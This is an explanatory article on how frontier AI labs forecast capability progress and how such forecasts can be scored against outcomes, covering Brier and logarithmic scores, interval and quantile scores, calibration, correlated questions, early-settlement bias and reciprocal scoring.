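# AI forecasting inside AI labs, and how to check the forecasts against outcomes

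## What AI forecasting is and why AI labs do it

AI forecasting is the practice of estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them and what will follow from that use. Academics, hobbyists and research institutes make these forecasts, and so do "frontier labs", the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. The labs are unusual forecasters because they see unreleased models and internal data before anyone else does, can partly bring about what they predict, and have a financial interest in whether other people believe their predictions.

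Strictly, a forecast is a statement about a future event or quantity, with a date and ideally a probability or a range. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Claude's code was roughly on a par with its engineers' code and expected it to be better "within the year". This forecast has a date but no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic meant 55% or 95%. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* raises the same problem with an earlier and larger prediction. Phrases such as "we expect" suggest a probability above one half, but other statements leave it unclear.

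A target is a result that an organisation says it intends to reach by a certain date, such as OpenAI's aim of having an AI "research intern" by September 2026. A lab can hit a target by moving staff onto it, or miss one because its priorities changed, so the outcome is weaker evidence about the lab's foresight than the outcome of a forecast would be.

A scenario describes one way events could unfold, in enough detail to reason about, and its author need not think it the most likely one. Anthropic's June essay describes three scenarios: progress stalls while existing AI spreads through the economy, AI does most of the work of AI development while people still choose the direction, or AI systems design their own successors. Anthropic added that it thought a stall was unlikely, and giving a scenario a likelihood starts to turn it into a forecast.

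A nowcast estimates a present quantity that nobody can yet observe directly. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made one after spending 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Forecasts of the same quantity can hardly be more precise, since even people with access to the data are this uncertain about its present value.

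### What the questions are about

Some forecasting questions are about capabilities, such as a model's score on a benchmark (a standard test) or the length of task it can finish alone. Others are about adoption, such as the number of users, revenue, or the share of some kind of work that AI does. A third group is about AI's effects on the speed of research or on jobs and economic growth.

People who disagree about AI are often answering different questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction, distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it is deployed in ordinary products and when it measurably changes society. A researcher who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most valuable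 work) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. Electricity also took a long time to have a measurable effect. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it, although software spreads much faster than electric motors did.

The same review gives a starker example from a single 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median estimate was 2047 for when machines would outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap may reflect a real expectation that employers will be slow to automate, but its size suggests that the wording of the question also affected the answers a good deal.

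### Ways of forecasting

The simplest method is to fit a line to a series of measurements and extend it. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses two such fits, first predicting a model's rating on a public leaderboard from its release date and then predicting its benchmark scores from that rating. These forecasts will be wrong if the trend changes. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on computing power and model performance, keeps an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, so a forecast that extended the earlier line would have been too low.

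A scaling law is a curve that relates a model's performance to its size, its data or its training compute (the computation used to train it). Developers fit the curve to results from small, cheap models and use it to predict a large model's performance before they pay to train it.

Input models project how much compute, money and research labour will be available, then estimate how much a given capability requires. The best known, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, estimated the compute required by comparison with the human brain and gave a median date of about 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that the same kind of model gives dates around 2030 with newer trend data. This 20-year shift shows how sensitive the method is to its inputs, though the method does require forecasters to write down their assumptions.

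Some forecasts come from surveys of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts to track how their answers change. Experts know the technology but have almost no record of resolved predictions about AGI. Some evidence from a small dataset suggests that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they make the forecast.

In a tournament or a prediction market, many people answer the same questions, and a scoring rule or a cash stake rewards accuracy. Metaculus, an online platform that pools its users' forecasts, has a good record on short, well-specified questions. The median date for AGI that it showed users was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues point out that such a platform has to define AGI by something it can check, which narrows the target and probably makes the date earlier.

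Scenario writing works through a sequence of events to see whether the steps fit together. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, is known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research. Its staff also make numerical forecasts. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists staff members by name with their rankings in the previous year's forecasting survey.

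### What labs use forecasts for

The most practical use of AI forecasting is planning. A large training run ties up scarce chips, so a lab wants some idea of what it will get before committing them. Models first learn by predicting text, a stage called pretraining, and their error at that task is called the "loss". In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss doesn't cover the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

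Labs also need forecasts to plan safety work. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how some developers have published frameworks that specify dangerous capabilities in advance and tie test results to decisions about development and release. Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for AI that can do AI research. Safeguards take time to build, so to have them ready, a lab has to predict which threshold its models will cross next and when.

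Labs also forecast to persuade people. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience of economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here", and that they should expect science as a whole to speed up in the coming years. In *Import AI 477*, the newsletter issue where he printed the speech, Clark (2026) described himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and an agent behind it. His prediction about science has no number and no date beyond "the coming years", so it is hard to check against outcomes.

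Investors get more exact figures. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, summarising a *Financial Times* story that August, noted annualised revenue of $65 billion for July and an expectation of profit in the third quarter. (Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, usually one month's times twelve.)

Labs don't always have reason to exaggerate. A bold forecast may help a company raise money, but it may also invite regulation or frighten customers, and an overestimate used to plan a training run harms the lab itself. Sarma and colleagues still recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The use of forecasts for both fundraising and internal planning is a good argument for that independence. Outsiders seldom know whether a published number is the one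 the lab plans with.

### "AI and Compute"

Labs were publishing this kind of work well before the current boom. In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, released *AI and compute* (2018). Hernandez belonged to OpenAI's Foresight team, a small group that studied how fast AI was progressing and why. *AI and compute* found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold between the image classifier AlexNet and the Go program AlphaGo Zero. A two-year doubling, as in Moore's law for computer chips, would have given a sevenfold increase. (The first version gave 3.5 months, as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) records.) The post said that as long as the trend continued, it was worth preparing for systems far beyond those of the day.

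Readers drew bolder, opposing conclusions from the trend. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, used it to argue that AGI in the near term was plausible. Within two months, Carey (2018) objected in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at such a rate would soon become unaffordable. Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that if the progress of those years had taken a 300,000-fold increase in compute, each doubling had produced less progress than people supposed, and progress should slow once budgets could no longer keep up.

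Carey's doubts about the growth rate were sound. A doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 11.5 each year. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, which Sarma and colleagues cite, was four to five times a year, or a doubling every five to six months. Over five years, the first rate multiplies compute by about 200,000 and the second by 1,000 to 3,000. The 2018 post therefore described its own period well but, if treated as a forecast, would have been a poor guide to the next one. Its advice to prepare for far more capable systems has held up much better than its growth rate. Compute has also become a less reliable guide to capability. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took no more than 10^26 operations to train.

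### The Anthropic Institute and its counterparts

Amodei left OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, which launched the Anthropic Institute under Clark in March 2026. The Institute merged three existing teams, which stress-test models, study how people use them and track their economic effects. It started with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. In the announcement, Anthropic said the Institute was "currently working on efforts around forecasting AI progress" and pointed to its access to information that only the builders of frontier systems have. Anthropic also predicted "far more dramatic progress" in the next two years, a prediction that can't be scored as written.

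In the research agenda that the Institute published on 7 May, Anthropic listed four areas: economic diffusion, threats and resilience, AI systems in the wild, and AI-driven research and development. Forecasting is not a separate area, but it comes up within them. In the economic part, Anthropic calls for better data and "predictive ability" so that it can choose to deploy AI in ways that benefit the public. In the part on AI research, it asks what telemetry (routine automatic measurement) would reveal the overall speed of AI development and give early warning if AI systems began to improve themselves.

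*When AI builds itself* followed in June and is the closest thing to a forecast the Institute has issued. It uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that an AI completes with a given success rate, here 50%. Anthropic says the horizon rose from four minutes in March 2024 to about an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that, and that its doubling time had recently fallen from seven months to four. If the trend held, tasks that take a person days "could come into range this year", and tasks that take weeks could do so in 2027.

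Twelve hours in March 2026, doubling every four months, becomes about 57 hours, or seven working days, by December and about eleven working weeks by the end of 2027. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, it becomes 29 hours by December and 96 hours by the end of 2027, which are still "days" and, just about, "weeks". The forecast is worded so loosely that it would be correct whether or not the acceleration it describes is real. A range in hours would have been much more informative.

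Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work, which made the news (Campbell, 2026), is a nowcast, an estimate of the present. Forecasters need such measurements to project trends and check predictions, but publishing them does not commit the company to any forecast.

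Google DeepMind's closest public work to forecasting consists of definitions. "Levels of AGI" grades systems by capability and autonomy, and the Frontier Safety Framework names capabilities that call for extra precautions. Forecasters could use both to word their questions, though neither gives dates for when systems will reach these levels or capabilities.

OpenAI has gone further in publishing raw material. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how OpenAI's researchers use coding agents and what happens to their output. Four days later, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's internal loss trend in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It uses log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each piece of text that came next. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model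 at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposes that labs set common limits based partly on this scale, and that each lab not cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

The forecast for when OpenAI's models will reach that window depends heavily on which part of the curve is extended. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR and found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate and about five months at the newer one, which is based on less than a year of models.

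## How forecasts are scored

Scoring starts with resolution, which means deciding the outcome of a question by criteria written beforehand. Anthropic's forecast about the quality of Claude's code is hard to resolve, because people can reasonably disagree about what makes code better. It would be easier to resolve a lab's forecast that its model had an 80% chance of passing a named test by 31 December. A scoring rule is a formula that turns the 80% and the outcome into a number. The lab's average score over many questions can then be compared with that of anyone else who answered the same questions.

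### Yes-or-no events

The best-known rule for yes-or-no questions dates from 1950 and takes its name from its inventor, Glenn Brier. If p is the stated probability, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

Brier score = (p − y)²

The 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the model passes and 0.64 if it fails. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each. Lower scores are better, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes as the convention in most recent work. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), an influential earlier paper, treats scores as rewards, so it gives the same formulas with a minus sign.

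A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. To see that the Brier score is strictly proper, take a forecaster who believes the probability is q but reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can change only the term (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. If the forecaster believes the probability is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 90% gives 0.25, and reporting 100% gives 0.30.

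Rules that look just as sensible can fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between p and y, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for answering honestly and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so exaggerating would be the better strategy. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster favoured the right side of 50%, gives the same credit for 51% as for 99%. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that several evaluations of AI forecasters report accuracy, and they advise against using it as the main measure.

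The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it is −ln p if the event occurs and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The expected score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, so this rule is strictly proper too.

The two rules differ most in what they charge for a confident miss:

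| Probability given to an event that doesn't happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

Raising the probability on a wrong answer from 99% to 99.9% adds less than 0.02 to the Brier score but 2.3 to the logarithmic score. A single 100% forecast that turns out wrong makes the average logarithmic score infinitely bad, however good the other forecasts are.

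The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose nine of ten events happen, and one forecaster gave each event a 99% chance while another gave each 80%. The first has the better average Brier score, 0.098 against 0.100, but the second has the better logarithmic score, 0.36 against 0.47 (lower is better for both). Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and that this is unavoidable. Among forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

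There is a good case for using the logarithmic score for forecasts about dangerous capabilities, since a lab that is 99.9% sure its model can't do something, and is wrong, has made a much worse mistake than one that was 90% sure. But the score is sensitive to errors in resolution. Paleka and colleagues cite an automated system that resolved between 1% and 5% of its questions wrongly. If 3% of questions resolve the wrong way, a forecaster who is certain of an event should report 97%.

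### Quantities

Many AI forecasts are about numbers, such as a benchmark score or a year's revenue. A forecaster can express uncertainty about a number through quantiles. The 90% quantile (or 90th percentile) is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of falling below. Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, scores a quantile r at level τ against an outcome y:

τ × (y − r) if y is above r

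(1 − τ) × (r − y) if y is below r

If a forecaster's 90% quantile for a benchmark is 80, a result of 94 gives a penalty of 0.9 × 14 = 12.6, while a result of 66, equally far below, gives a penalty of 0.1 × 14 = 1.4. These unequal weights mean that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the 90% quantile they actually believe. Raising the forecast by a point reduces the penalty by 0.9 if the result lands above it and adds 0.1 if the result lands below. The expected penalty therefore keeps falling until a result below the forecast is nine times as likely as a result above, which happens at the 90% quantile.

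A central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, and Gneiting and Raftery recommend scoring it with the interval score. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is the width, u − l, plus a penalty of 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so the penalty is 20 times that distance.

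Suppose, as an invented example, that a benchmark ends the year at 94. A forecaster whose 90% interval was 20 to 50 scores 30 for the interval's width plus 20 for each of the 44 points by which it missed, which is 30 + 20 × 44 = 910. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 20 to 95 scores 75, all of it for width, and even a forecast of 0 to 100, which rules nothing out, would have scored only 100. A narrow interval can still score better when it misses by a little. If the benchmark had ended at 52, the interval of 20 to 50 would have scored 30 + 20 × 2 = 70, slightly better than the 75 for the wide interval that contained the result.

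The interval score is proper because it is the sum of the quantile losses at the interval's two ends, multiplied by 2/α, as *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) explains. In the example, the quantile loss is 0.05 × 74 = 3.7 for the 5% quantile of 20 and 0.95 × 44 = 41.8 for the 95% quantile of 50. The sum is 45.5, and multiplying by 2/α gives 910 again.

Checking only how often intervals contain the outcome and how narrow they are can favor the worse forecasting method. Gneiting and Raftery showed this in a simulation of three methods for producing 95% intervals, with 100,000 forecasts from each. All three methods' intervals contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest intervals averaged 3.79 units wide, but its intervals shrank to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain. Its interval score was 10.64, worse than the 9.55 of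 a method whose intervals averaged 4.00 units.

Some forecasters give a whole probability distribution. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, applies the Brier score to every possible threshold and adds up the results:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or less, and 1{x ≥ y} is 1 for thresholds at or above the actual outcome y and 0 for those below it. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to benchmark scores of 40, 60 and 80, and the result is 80. Between 40 and 60, F(x) is 1/3, which adds 20 × (1/3)² = 2.2 to the forecaster's score. Between 60 and 80, F(x) is 2/3, which adds 20 × (2/3)² = 8.9. The total is 11.1.

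For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the distance from the outcome, so a forecast of 60 that is off by 20 scores 20. This is useful for AI forecasts because an executive's single figure and a research group's full distribution can be scored on the same scale. The comparison is fair, though a little hard on the executive, whose score is the full error because the forecast left out the uncertainty.

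Improper rules can also reward biased forecasts when the forecasts are distributions. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated the failure times of 10,000 products and invented five forecasters to predict them. One had the most information and used it correctly. Another had the same information but consistently expected failures too early. Under the CRPS, the correct forecaster beat the biased one, 0.495 to 0.576 (lower is better), and the logarithmic score ranked them in the same order. Under the improper "linear" score, which is the probability density a forecaster gave to the outcome, the biased forecaster came first.

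### Calibration, sharpness and skill

An average score gives little idea of what a forecaster is doing wrong. One common check is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 30% of the events that a forecaster gave a 30% chance should happen. Checking this takes a lot of forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 80% to each of ten independent events will see six or fewer of them happen about one time in eight, and could then look overconfident.

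It takes on the order of 100 different questions to tell skill from lucky guesses, according to *the forecasting proficiency test*. It was written by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that first identified "superforecasters" (people with top accuracy records, mostly on world events). Almost nobody has a forecasting record that long on advanced AI, and Sarma and colleagues count this gap among the field's main weaknesses.

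A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes a simulated forecaster who ignored all current information and issued the same long-run distribution every day, like someone who predicts July temperatures from past Julys. On the standard check, this forecaster looked as well calibrated as an ideal one who used all the available information. The ideal forecaster's distributions were sharper, meaning more concentrated, with a standard deviation of 1 compared with 1.41 for the uninformed forecaster. The paper recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

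Paleka and colleagues give an example of how calibration can mislead an evaluator. One of 100 cardinals is about to become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This second forecaster looks badly calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true and none of the 0.5% forecasts did. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the informed forecaster first, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

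Skill is accuracy relative to a baseline forecast, a simple rule that anyone could have followed. For scores where zero is perfect,

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score ÷ baseline's average score)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is the same as the baseline, and a negative value is worse than the baseline. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.15 has a skill of 0.40 against a baseline that always predicts 50%, but 0.25 against a more accurate baseline that scores 0.20.

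In AI, the obvious baseline is to extend the past trend. Benchmark scores and revenue have risen so steadily that predicting further increases takes no special insight. But whether a forecast beats the baseline can depend on the trend's start date. Epoch AI's capability index began rising faster in April 2024, so a line fitted only to later data would have been much harder to beat than one fitted to the whole series. The evaluator should therefore publish the baseline before the outcomes are known.

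According to Gneiting and Raftery, skill scores are also generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, so forecasters can sometimes expect a better score by reporting probabilities that differ from their beliefs. For the Brier score, this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

Scores are comparable only on the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. Even a perfectly informed forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25 on a coin toss. Anyone who gives 5% to events that happen 5% of the time expects 0.0475. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly and guesses at the coin tosses averages 0.125. A forecaster who gives every rare event 5% but scores 0.15 on the coin tosses averages about 0.10, the better (lower) score. If the rare events matter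 most, as they often do in AI safety, the evaluator should score them separately.

### The choice of scale

Suppose a benchmark score ends the year at 94%, after one forecaster predicted 88% and another predicted 99%. The forecast of 99% was closer in percentage points, with an error of 5 against 6. But the model got 6% of questions wrong, and the first forecaster expected twice that share (12%) while the second expected a sixth of it (1%), so the first was closer as a ratio.

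Log-odds give another way to measure the error. The log-odds of a score s are ln(s / (1 − s)), so 88% becomes 1.99, 94% becomes 2.75 and 99% becomes 4.60. Measured against the actual score of 94%, the forecast of 88% was off by 0.76 and the forecast of 99% by 1.84, so the 88% forecast was closer on this scale, even though it was further off in percentage points.

Quantities that grow exponentially raise the same problem. If the time horizon turns out to be 16 hours, a forecast of 4 hours is off by 12 hours and a forecast of 40 hours by 24. As ratios, though, the low forecast was wrong by a factor of 4 and the high one by a factor of 2.5. Errors in hours are kinder to forecasters who expect slow growth, because a forecast can't fall below zero but can overshoot without limit. (A pace multiplier, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed a forecast implied, is yet another scale.)

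Gneiting and Raftery proved that quantile loss remains proper after any transformation that preserves the order of the values. Forecasters therefore have the same reason to be honest whether they are scored in hours or in logarithms of hours, so propriety doesn't determine which scale to use. The logarithmic score avoids this choice when forecasters give full probability densities, because a change of scale shifts everybody's score by the same amount, but few people publish forecasts of AI as densities.

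Ratios seem the better default for compute, revenue and time horizons, because forecasters mostly disagree about growth rates. The choice is harder for benchmarks, because log-odds keep an error near the ceiling from looking trivial but also magnify noise there. On a test with 100 questions, going from 98% to 99% takes one more correct answer and moves the log-odds by 0.70, nearly as much as going from 88% to 94%, which takes six more. An evaluator who picks the scale after seeing the results can choose which forecast scores best.

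### Correlated questions

A forecaster who gets twenty AI questions right in one year may have been right only about how fast models would improve. If models improve faster than expected, their scores on coding, mathematics and science tests will probably all be higher than expected, and revenue may be too.

Statisticians handle this with an effective sample size. When n results each have a correlation of ρ with every other, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. The results therefore carry as much information as

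n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 20 / 10.5, or about two. More questions hardly help, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also two. With a correlation of 0.1, twenty questions are worth about seven and no number of questions is worth more than ten.

When two forecasters answer the same questions, some of their luck is shared and cancels out when the evaluator compares their scores. The evaluator should then check whether the differences between their scores are correlated across questions. If one forecaster expects fast progress and the other expects slow progress, those differences will still be highly correlated.

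Contests with correlated questions also reward gambling. For example, twenty questions might all resolve yes if progress is fast and no if it is slow, with even odds. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and scores 0.25. A gambler who says 90% on every question scores either 0.01 or 0.81, for a much worse average of 0.41. But half the time the gambler finishes far ahead, so gamblers will take the top places in a large contest. Paleka and colleagues call this a winner's curse, and quote the winner of a 2022 contest who admitted to choosing answers for the best chance of finishing first.

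Whoever forecasts a single year of AI best may only have been the luckiest of those who bet on fast progress. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts made at the start of each. For a lab, five questions a year for four years would be better evidence of skill than twenty questions in one year.

### Questions that settle early

Compare two forecasts from 2025: that some model will reach 90% on a benchmark before 2029, and that none will. If a model gets there in 2026, the pessimistic forecast has failed and the optimistic one has succeeded, two years before the deadline. If no model gets there in 2026, nothing has been settled. A forecast that was too slow can be proved wrong early, while one that was too fast usually has to wait for its deadline. (There are exceptions, for instance if the benchmark's owners withdraw it.)

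Scoring only settled questions before all the deadlines have passed biases the record, because a milestone can count as a success early but as a failure only at its deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 40% chance of happening by the end of 2028, and 40% is exactly right. By the end of 2026, 15 of them have happened. An evaluator who scores only settled questions finds 15 successes out of 15 and concludes that the forecaster was far too cautious. An overconfident forecaster who gave every milestone 95% would have a near-perfect Brier score of 0.0025 at that point, but can expect to finish with about 0.54, against 0.24 for the accurate one.

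Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrated this bias by simulating 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew every probability exactly. The perfect forecasts looked too low at every check until the last deadline had passed. Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved questions from Metaculus. Only 35 had deadlines after the data was collected, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points at a given forecast. The remedy is to score a question only after its deadline, even if the answer is known sooner.

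Early settlement may also change what forecasters report. In *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026), Hoga and Lehmann analyse a forecaster who receives a score as soon as the answer is known and values earlier rewards more. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, including a 20% chance of happening early, and the forecaster values an early reward 50% more than a late one. The best report under the Brier score is then (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 55%.

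Hoga and Lehmann studied 202 active Metaculus forecasters. Events given a 25% forecast happened 23.2% of the time when the date of the answer was fixed, as with an election, and 17.1% of the time when the event could happen at any time before a deadline. The gap remained when they compared each forecaster's answers only with that person's other answers and balanced the mix of topics.

Another possible explanation, besides impatience, is that people overestimate the chance of change. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts were too low on a limited set of questions with the wording reversed (asking whether something would not happen), which is hard to explain by a general bias of that kind. Half of the forecasts they studied were for no more than 118 days ahead, and they expect the distortion to be greater over longer periods.

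Forecasts of this kind tend to be too high, but an evaluator who includes early settlements makes them look lower than they are. An evaluator who makes that mistake with AI forecasts could therefore miss overconfidence about fast progress. The incentive to predict early dates probably applies to lab executives too, even though nobody pays them by the Brier score, because a bold prediction that comes true next year brings attention at once, while one that fails in ten years has few consequences now.

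### Dates that stay open for years

A forecast of when AGI will arrive could stay open for decades, but an evaluator can start scoring it much sooner. A probability distribution over arrival dates implies a probability that AGI will have arrived by any given day. The evaluator chooses a series of checkpoint dates in advance and, at each one, applies the Brier score to the probability the forecaster gave to AGI having arrived by then.

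Take two invented forecasts for a milestone that arrives in the middle of 2027:

| Checkpoint | Has it happened? | Fast forecaster | Score | Slow forecaster | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | No | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| End of 2027 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 15% | 0.7225 |
| End of 2028 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 30% | 0.49 |

The slow forecaster leads after the first checkpoint, but by the end of 2028 the fast one is well ahead, with a total of 0.29 against 1.215. If the milestone had not arrived by then, the totals would have been 1.09 for the fast forecaster and 0.115 for the slow one. Each checkpoint could have hurt either forecaster's score, which isn't true when an evaluator waits for the event and then looks up who predicted it. Three checkpoints on one milestone are still far from independent tests, since an early arrival counts in the fast forecaster's favour at every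 later date.

Hoga and Lehmann consider fixed checkpoint dates the best remedy in most fields for the incentive to predict early, provided that forecasters are also rewarded only at the checkpoint. A few checkpoints capture less detail than a full distribution. With checkpoints every month or every day, the sum of their scores approaches the CRPS, cut off at the present. Taggart and colleagues show that this cut-off version remains proper for the part of the forecast up to the cut-off.

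They also show that forecasts of quantiles can still be scored properly when outcomes are only known up to a cut-off date, unlike forecasts of averages. Suppose an evaluator scores median dates at the end of 2028, and the event still hasn't happened. The evaluator replaces any later date with the end of 2028. A median of the end of 2026 then counts as two years too early and gets a penalty of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Medians of 2033 and 2050 both get no penalty so far, which is correct because nothing has happened yet to show which is better.

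A forecast's average date depends on the probabilities it assigns to the distant future, which early evidence can't check. Two forecasters could assign the same probabilities through 2030, totaling 50%, and then one could put the remaining 50% on 2035 and the other on 2100. Their average dates would differ by more than 30 years. Labs that want others to check their forecasts should publish a median or a few quantiles instead of an average ("expected") year.

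Forecasters also start at different times. To check how well people predict one year ahead, the evaluator should include every forecast that is at least a year old and leave out every newer one, even if the event has already happened. Keeping the newer forecasts that have already come true would bring back the early-settlement bias. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019) develops this idea for studies that end on a known date, and the resulting score is still best for forecasters who give the true probabilities.

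### Reciprocal scoring

Checkpoints don't help with questions that won't resolve for a very long time, or ever, such as how many people AI accidents will kill this century or how much a particular law would slow AI research. For these, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring people on how well they predict each other's forecasts. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions, measured by squared distance, earn larger prizes.

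If the other group consists of careful people trying to get the right answer, the best way to predict their answer should be to work it out carefully oneself, but this isn't guaranteed. Karger and colleagues describe three forecasters who must estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they win a prize only if all three agree. The prize is the same whether they agree on zero or on 500 million. They won't settle on a low-effort answer if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the work, and if they expect serious work to lead others to the same figure.

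Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that would resolve. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They promised one group prizes for the best Brier scores, and a second, the reciprocal group, prizes for the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. They promised a control group prizes by lottery. On a standardised measure of error in the median forecasts, where lower is better, the typical score was −0.53 in the Brier group, −0.52 in the reciprocal group and −0.34 in the control group. When they scored the full range of each person's forecasts, the Brier group did slightly better than the reciprocal group, −0.61 against −0.51.

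The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but weaker evidence that it works for questions about the distant future, the use Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. On questions about the next few weeks, the superforecasters were more accurate than everyone else, so trying to predict their answers also pushed people toward accurate ones. Nobody knows whether any panel is accurate about AI in 2045, and forecasters who all share a mistake will still predict each other very well.

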